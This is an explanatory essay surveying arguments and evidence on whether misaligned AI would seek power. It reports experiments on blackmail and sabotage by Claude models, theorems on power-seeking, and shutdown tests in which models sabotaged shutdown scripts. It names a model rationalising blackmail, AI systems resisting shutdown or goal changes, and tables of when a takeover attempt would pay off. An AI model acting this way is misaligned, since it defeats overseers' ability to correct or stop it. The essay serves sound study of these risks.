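Thorstad replies that a superintelligence need not understand people so poorly. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded request. Thorstad put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, an already outdated OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, answering that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

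A developer can now tell an AI what to do in ordinary language and expect it to infer most of what the instructions leave out. The boat-racing agent, by contrast, had no information about what a race was for. An AI misunderstanding its instructions is therefore a less likely cause of catastrophe than it seemed when many of the classic examples appeared.

But an AI can understand a value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. A model's answer to a question about tumours is also weak evidence of what it would do if it had the means and a strong reason to act. In one response that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model acknowledged that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but called the situation an ethical grey area and put its assigned goal first.

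However, models that know a set of values better do seem somewhat more likely to act on them, at least after one kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to do better on the blackmail test, which the constitution does not mention.

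Models gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models do not fully identify with the character Anthropic wants them to adopt. A model's ability to describe good values is therefore an unreliable measure of how far it has adopted them.

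### What is known about instilling values

*Teaching Claude Why* reports some of the most detailed public evidence on how to give a large model the intended values. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then ran three tests in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average.

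| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

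Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of scenarios resembling the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave guidance. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

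The model trained on the advice also behaved best on an automated assessment that covered more kinds of misaligned behaviour than the three tests. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on a test can therefore make a model look safer while making its remaining faults harder to find.

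In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, not blackmail. The benefits of the documents survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, which could have erased them. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the benefits would survive training that rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not prevent a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

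These results count against the idea that training can produce only a superficial imitation of good values, but they leave a lot of room for failure. Seven months later, Lindsey was less hopeful, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had shown that some methods carry over to new situations much better than others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its ideals.

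Good behaviour in current models would not show that superintelligent ones will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem, and say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

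People have to recognise an AI's bad behaviour to correct it. *Returning to ARC*, a post about AI alignment research, says that even optimists typically expect methods for preventing malicious behaviour to fail once people cannot recognise it even after someone points it out. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for that to happen. The post calls it plausible that all of these methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and predicts that they will fail at around the same time.

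## Would an AI with the wrong goals seek power over people?

Bostrom argues that such an AI would seek power over people, based on his theses of orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is his name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are true, an AI won't necessarily care about people just because it is intelligent, and it may have reason to take control from them even if its final goal sounds harmless.

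### Can a very intelligent AI have any goal?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could apply that skill to curing diseases or counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

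As Hendrycks noted, an AI might know what is right without doing it. Bostrom adds that an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else moral understanding requires. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around it, for example by booking painful dental work on Tuesdays.

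The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that training is likely to produce a sand-counting AI.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest another way intelligence could influence goals. If others can partly observe an AI's goals, the AI might change them to bargain or make threats more effectively. AI systems in highly competitive environments might therefore end up with nearly the same goals. This would be an exception to orthogonality, but it isn't reassuring, because the AIs would share whichever goals worked best for bargaining with or threatening other agents.

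### Why different goals might lead to similar behaviour

Omohundro expected sufficiently powerful AI systems to seek self-improvement, clearer goals and more rational behaviour, as well as self-protection, resources and stable goals. Bostrom's later list is similar but adds better technology.

The argument is simplest for survival. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess machine, it can't do its job once it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends this reasoning to any goal that takes time, because an early shutdown leaves the goal less fully achieved. But Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI might let people switch off one copy if another would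 continue its work.

Resources such as energy, matter and computing power are useful for almost any project. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan better and defend that region. However, Bostrom accepts that seeking more resources may not be worthwhile for an AI that lacks the technology to exploit them easily, or whose rivals already control them.

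Self-improvement helps an AI because better planning lets it achieve more of its goals, whatever they are. Omohundro adds that a single improvement benefits everything the system does afterwards. Extra intelligence also has drawbacks, so an agent won't always seek it. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that could rely on expert advice might also gain little from becoming more intelligent.

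An AI has reason to prevent changes to its goals. Omohundro imagines someone giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. Its future self would then destroy what its present self values, so the agent has reason to prevent the change. As an exception, he says an agent might adopt the goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, and reveal this to others as a deterrent.

None of these instrumental goals is about people, but people control the off switches, own most of the resources and can retrain the AI. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then destroy them once it expected that doing so would produce more.

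### Does having a use for power mean seizing it?

Thorstad argues that the usual case for power-seeking runs together three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

He uses the example of a bank robbery to show why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together.

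The third claim needs a further argument, because agents can pursue power in moderation. Most people seek money or influence at times, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

The best reply is that a superintelligence might lack the restraints people have. People have scruples and expect to fail if they try to seize a country, but some who had few scruples and good odds have done it. If orthogonality is true, a superintelligence need not have scruples, and its abilities could give it much less reason to expect failure. Human distaste for ruling also comes partly from wanting a quiet life, and an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself may not share that wish.

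This reply shows how the third claim could be true of some AI systems, but not that it would be true of most. Thorstad's robber could already get away with the crime, so only his scruples stop him. So the main question is whether a misaligned AI would have scruples strong enough to outweigh what it could gain. The experiments on Claude suggest that developers can instil some scruples but can't yet rely on them in unfamiliar situations.

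The risk of failure matters more for less powerful systems. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI has to weigh a risky attempt against what it could achieve by cooperating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would achieve 100 units of its goal if it gained control and none if it tried and failed.

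| What the AI expects if it cooperates | Units of its goal achieved | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| People let it pursue most of its goal | 90 | Over 90% |
| People let it pursue half of its goal | 50 | Over 50% |
| People will soon retrain it to want something else | 5 | Over 5% |

An AI that expected people to replace its goals might therefore try to take power even if it was very unlikely to succeed. Scruples would raise the chance of success it needed before trying. If the AI in the middle row counted the attempt itself as a loss of 30 units, it would need a chance above 80%. If it counted the attempt as a loss of 60, no chance would be high enough. But a superintelligence with many possible routes to power could choose the one it objected to least. For example, an AI that objected only to violence might take control by persuasion.

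### What can we predict without knowing an AI's goals?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to examine how much of the instrumental convergence thesis is true when stated precisely. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in a set of possible outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values it places on the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

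Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by supposing that it gets its values at random. The random process favours no outcome over another and can produce any pattern of values, though the agent will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

In this framework, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Suppose option A offers every lottery that option B offers, and some others. A random agent is then more likely to choose A, but not certain to, since both options may offer its favourite lottery. If A extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose A, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

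Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could get much the same one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney can compare some of these options by relabelling outcomes, so that a choice between tea and coffee gives as much power as a choice between milk and juice. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

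His proof uses a simple example with four outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows how likely each of two agents is to get an outcome it likes.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
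| Hard to please: likes one outcome and cares nothing for the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent a bad outcome, while the other wants the power to promote a good one. We need to know how common each kind is before we can say which option a random agent would probably choose.

This problem shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could not be in a better position, whatever it values, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Absolute power would double the chance of success for the agent that is hard to please, though the other agent would gain nothing if it could already eliminate the outcome it hates. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or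 the downsides of seeking power are very large. The thesis is more informative about a superintelligence that could realistically dominate the world than about one AI among many in a world where nobody can hope for that much control.

One agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to defer, as people and a misaligned superintelligence probably would.

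The larger gap in the argument is that AI systems don't get their values at random. Tarsney says their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power, or they might be aligned well enough to use it harmlessly. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Would a rational AI protect its goals?

An AI that didn't mind people correcting its goals would be much easier to make safe. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an AI can be rational without minding such corrections. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal will not achieve it, but by then the goal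 is no longer the agent's own. So the agent never fails to take the means required by a goal it still has.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her decision will prevent one. Southan and colleagues answer that depriving yourself of the means to your goal is normally irrational, but not when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after you have lost the goal.

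Another critic illustrated the objection with a machine that makes paperclips. Suppose it makes ten a day and could alter itself so that from tomorrow it wants cakes instead. If it judges plans only by today's paperclips, keeping its goal and changing it both score ten. If it counts the paperclips from both days, keeping its goal scores twenty and changing it scores ten, so it will keep the goal.

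The critics have the better argument about what such an AI would do. If it judges the future by its present goals, it will tend to protect those goals, whether or not abandoning them would be irrational. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that an AI with random desires would be somewhat biased towards preserving them. Southan accepted in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

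The timing argument suggests that an AI could have goals without being attached to keeping them, but such an AI may be hard to build. A participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI designed to satisfy whatever goals it had at each moment would want to give itself very easy ones.

### Which AI systems would have less reason to seek power?

An AI with only short-term goals has less to gain from lasting power. A trading agent that cared only about today's trades would have no reason to survive past the market's close, although it might still block a shutdown at noon. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, treats long-term motivations as a prerequisite for serious power-seeking, but expects AI systems to develop them by default. Companies have a reason to want such motivations, since an AI that manages a project for months has to care about more than today.

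A limited goal would not necessarily stop an AI from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but a perfect maximiser would continue if checking had no downside and it had no better use for its time. Even a small downside would eventually make it stop, and a war with humanity would be a large one. An AI designed to stop once it was 99% sure of success would be safer still.

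Aversion to risk could also deter an AI from trying to take control. Suppose it could have 400 units of computing power by cooperating, or gamble on a 50% chance of 1,000 units and otherwise get nothing. If it values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 500 on average, so the AI will take it. If it values computing power by the square root of the amount, cooperation is worth 20 and the gamble only about 16, so it will cooperate. But the same AI would gamble once its chance of success passed about 63%, so risk aversion offers less protection against a superintelligence that is confident of winning. Risk aversion could even encourage a takeover if the AI thought leaving people in charge was riskier.

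Developers might instead build in constraints. Omohundro warns that a powerful AI would treat these as problems to solve. If its designers made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another program to carry out the changed computations. Barriers and narrow rules do carry this risk, but an AI that cared about what the rule protected would have no reason to look for a loophole. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would outweigh the benefits of seeking it. He adds that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion.

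An AI might also accept human control because it is unsure what people want. Russell's preferred remedy for the coffee robot is to give it this uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what a person values but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

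Suppose the action would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the robot thinks it has a 60% chance of doing good. Acting immediately is worth 2 units on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 6, because the person will stop the action whenever it would do harm. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 4. In this example, the robot does better by deferring whenever the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would overrule anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. Overruling a person can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

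The approach works only if the robot already wants what the person wants. An AI with other goals would have no reason to treat a person's decision to switch it off as helpful advice.

Finally, an AI might not maximise expected utility. Omohundro argues that advanced systems would come close to doing so, because anything else would leave them open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might pay a dollar for each of three moves and end up back where they started.

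According to Riley Harris's *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, predicting AI behaviour in this way requires three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what maximisers will do. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that the case for expecting AI to behave like a maximiser fails.

All three claims are open to doubt. Bostrom notes that an agent loses little from inconsistency if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it. The traveller could also keep the circular preferences and refuse any move that would complete the circle. Tarsney's two agents choose different options even though both maximise expected utility.

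Tarsney's theorems assume a maximiser, so they may not apply directly to real AI systems. But an agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to seek power. People have inconsistent preferences and often settle for what is good enough, but some have still become dictators.

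## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. The best-known attempt is Turner, Smith and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Like Tarsney, they ask what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its goals, but they use a standard model from reinforcement learning.

### Power in a Markov decision process

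A Markov decision process is a simplified world of separate states, like the positions in a board game. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action together determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*ᵗ of its value, where the discount rate *γ* lies between 0 and 1. An agent with *γ* close to 1 is far-sighted, since it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total on average.

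The reward function plays the part of a final goal. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions *R*:

power of state *s* = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total the agent can expect starting from *s* with the goal *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns the rest of the total into an average per step. Without it, power would usually grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

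Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to a junction, from which it can enter a workshop or a library. Shutdown, the workshop and the library are final states, which the agent can never leave. Each state has an independent random reward that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. At the junction, it can pick the better of two final states. The higher of two such random rewards is 2/3 on average, so its power there is 2/3. A very far-sighted agent can ignore the single step it spends at the junction, so it will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the three final states, which is true for one third of reward functions.

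### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of one third depends on a particular way of choosing rewards at random. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any set of rewards, so they counted permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. If the three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six permutations.

| Shutdown | Workshop | Library | Best choice for a far-sighted agent |
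|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Workshop |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Workshop |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Library |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Library |

Four of the six permutations favour staying on, as would be true for any three different numbers. Under the paper's definition, "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many permutations favour the first option as favour the second. This allows ties, so "most" can mean exactly half.

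The paper's two main theorems compare the futures open to an agent. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after we swap the labels of some states, its possible futures include a copy of the other's. For example, the junction's futures include a copy of shutdown's, because the agent can enter the workshop and stay there.

The first theorem is that, for most reward functions, states with more options have more power. The second is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region by any other route, then most reward functions favour the action that leaves more options. Both theorems hold for every discount rate.

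The proofs work by pairing reward functions. Whenever shutdown is the best choice in the example, swapping its reward with the workshop's makes the workshop best. Every reward function that favours the smaller set of options therefore has a partner that favours the larger set, and no two share a partner. This means at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

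Turner and colleagues also prove that far-sighted agents tend not to end up in any particular final state if they could reach others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's normal score.

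However, more power is not always better. Power is an average over goals, so a route can lead to more power by being far better for a few goals, even if it is slightly worse for all the others. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Turner and colleagues concluded that far-sighted optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems in the working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and concentrates on three in a later paper. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which an AI would have to do to disempower humanity but might also do without wanting to disempower anyone. "Power"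 in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and Thorstad points out that an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

An AI that wants to stay on might try to control the people who can turn it off, but it could instead hide a copy of itself or make itself too useful to turn off. To derive conquest from the theorems, one would have to show that the futures open to an AI that attempts conquest include a copy of those open to an AI that cooperates. That isn't obvious, because a failed attempt could end in shutdown, and even a successful one might close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

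### Dreamland

The results also depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose developers leave the workshop and the library unchanged but replace the shutdown state with an entrance to five harmless final states, in each of which the agent counts a different breed of sheep. There are now seven final states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to count sheep is best in five cases out of seven. Power is also higher at the entrance, at 5/6, than at the junction.

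Thorstad calls a larger version of this "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can move among freely but never leave. If most agents would choose to enter, developers could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are all much the same, and value them accordingly, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and we could infer little about whether an AI would accept shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

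Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, and the example supports it. If the agent values all five breeds of sheep equally, counting sheep is best only one third of the time, just as shutdown was. If it also values the workshop and the library equally, the figure rises to one half. The figure depends on how many outcomes the agent regards as different, and that depends on its goals.

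A defender of the theorems could argue that the outside world can differ in many more ways that an AI might care about than a flock of imaginary sheep can. This is plausible, because developers train AI systems to do useful work in that world. But it is a claim about what training makes AI systems care about, which the theorems can't establish.

Dreamland might also be less safe in practice than in the model, where nobody can interrupt a dream. A real AI would need a computer and electricity to keep dreaming, so unless it didn't mind the dream ending, it could have the same reason to resist shutdown as Bostrom's AI that calculates the digits of pi.

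### What would randomly chosen desires favour?

Gallow also supposes that an AI has random desires, but describes outcomes in finer detail. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, the outcome includes the choice that led to it. An AI that wants to calculate pi might therefore prefer not to stop calculating to turn humanity's atoms into computers, even if it would end up with more computers. Gallow assumes that we have no reason to expect the AI to like any outcome more than another, and that we can't learn anything about how much it likes the others from how much it likes one.

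On these assumptions, an AI making a single choice is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If there are *n* options, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. With three options, that minimum is 25%, so no option can have more than a 50% chance.

One of the three biases Gallow finds is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with many possible results mixes outcomes the AI likes with outcomes it dislikes, so it is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the AI has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable option, a 33% chance of choosing the next and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

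The AI is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes instead of being left with one. If its liking for each of the three outcomes follows the same probability distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

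The remaining bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, can be much larger. Gallow imagines a game in which the AI sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there were ten prizes and the AI had to take the last one after refusing the others, it would take the first only one time in ten.

This bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's games, the AI can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so the bias favours playing. Gallow also doubts that these biases would make an AI likely to exterminate people. People's response to an attack would be hard to predict, so attacking could leave a great deal to chance, and a world without other agents might present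 fewer choices.

The equal odds between pairs of options are less reassuring when the options are long plans. Suppose an AI can choose from 100 plans, of which one refuses a factory and 99 acquire it and use it in different ways. If the AI is equally likely to choose any of the plans, it has a 99% chance of acquiring the factory. This resembles the prize game and suggests that the bias towards further choices could extend to acquiring resources. However, 99% is too high if the AI cares little about the differences between the 99 uses, for the same reason that five breeds of sheep may count as one outcome.

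### Are trained goals like random ones?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his genes and upbringing make it very unlikely that he could have had those values. Suppose he could also blackmail her, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. A crime now has the highest value in three quarters of the permutations, but having these extra options hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

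Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that didn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Two later papers are attempts to make the theorems more applicable to real AI systems.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents behave optimally. It considers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function and produces an agent. The procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever its settings lead to shutdown, rearranging them leads to something else. If *n* rearrangements always have this effect and never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the table of six permutations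 above, *n* is 2.

This covers agents that learn by trial and error. Turner and Tadepalli analyse one making its first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it can take five actions. For any action, at least four times as many settings lead the agent to favour one of the other four as lead it to favour that one. A procedure that took the same action whatever its settings would not be retargetable.

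Retargetability can also depend on ability. DQN, an early deep-learning method, was too poor at exploring to learn to leave the game's first room, whatever the rewards. Go-Explore, a later method, explores well enough that rewards could direct it to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents more inclined to seek power.

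If so, the good behaviour of weak agents would be poor evidence about stronger ones. But the theorem still gives every setting equal weight, while developers choose settings for the results they produce. If rewards can steer a method towards many outcomes, developers can also steer it towards a safe outcome, provided they can recognise one.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by considering only goals that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

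Suppose the agent faces a possible shutdown in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training doesn't determine how it values the states ahead, so we can swap their rewards and still have a goal that fits its past behaviour. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are *n* such states and the agent is far-sighted enough, at least *n* compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours accepting it. With nine such states, at least 90% of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving aside those that are indifferent.

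Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like researchers to relax. The agent must learn a goal, and the goal must be a random choice from the compatible set. Rewards can't be negative, which excludes agents for which continuing to exist is worse than stopping. The new situation must also be completely cut off from the states in training.

The assumption of a random choice is the hardest to accept, because it treats training as having no influence on what an agent values in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to its training. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that good values can carry over to unfamiliar situations too, though not reliably. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can behave well in training and still resist shutdown later, but the 90% in the example is not the probability that a real AI would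 resist.

### The argument from counting possible goals

Similar reasoning appears in an influential argument that AI systems will fake good behaviour. A model might do well in training because it has the intended goal, or because it has some other goal and behaves well to avoid correction. Many more goals fit the second description, so according to this argument, training will probably produce one of them.

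Turner criticises this argument in the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Counting possibilities in this way would also imply that neural networks should almost never work on new data, since there are vastly more ways to fit a set of training examples and fail on new data than to fit them and succeed. Networks often do work on new data, because training makes some solutions much more likely than others. To predict an AI's goals, we need to know which ones training makes likely, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

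Turner's view of the theorems has changed too. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that the theorems suggested an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. But in the paper with Tadepalli, Turner pointed out that training a network with rewards doesn't guarantee that the trained network will try to earn them. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function may therefore not describe what a trained agent does.

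Turner later called it a serious error not to have accepted this point sooner. Turner still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. For explaining the risk to other researchers, Turner thinks the paper on retargetable agents is better than the original because it has some chance of applying to realistic systems.

By September 2024, Turner had become much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning advanced AI. Turner sees no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. That leaves open the danger from systems that people do give tasks like running a company or a military campaign.

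## What have tests of AI systems and real incidents shown?

People can test trained AI systems and watch them at work, which provides evidence about their behavior that proofs about possible goals can't. Since 2025, researchers have put models in situations that gave the models a reason to resist shutdown or harm someone. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies' computers without being asked to.

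### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how each model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the researchers told it that requesting the next question would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script even when they were instructed not to interfere with it. The highest rate of sabotage was 97%. But the results varied widely, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

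Confusing instructions explain part of the behaviour. The researchers had asked the models both to finish the questions and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Schlatter and colleagues changed the wording, how often the models allowed the shutdown depended on how clearly and firmly they were told to. But ambiguity doesn't explain why models obeyed this instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions and normally takes priority over a user's requests.

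A model that sabotages a shutdown script to finish a quiz may be reasoning, like Russell's coffee robot, that it can't finish if it is switched off, which requires no drive to survive. Training might instead have left it with a habit of getting round whatever blocks a task. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but a habit may disappear in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas a model that plans would look for new ways to stay on.

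*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three conclusions that people might draw from such tests: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too unless people intervene, and that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment supports the first and makes the second plausible, but a model that ignores an instruction in order to finish a quiz might still stop if continuing would clearly kill people.

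### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated workplaces

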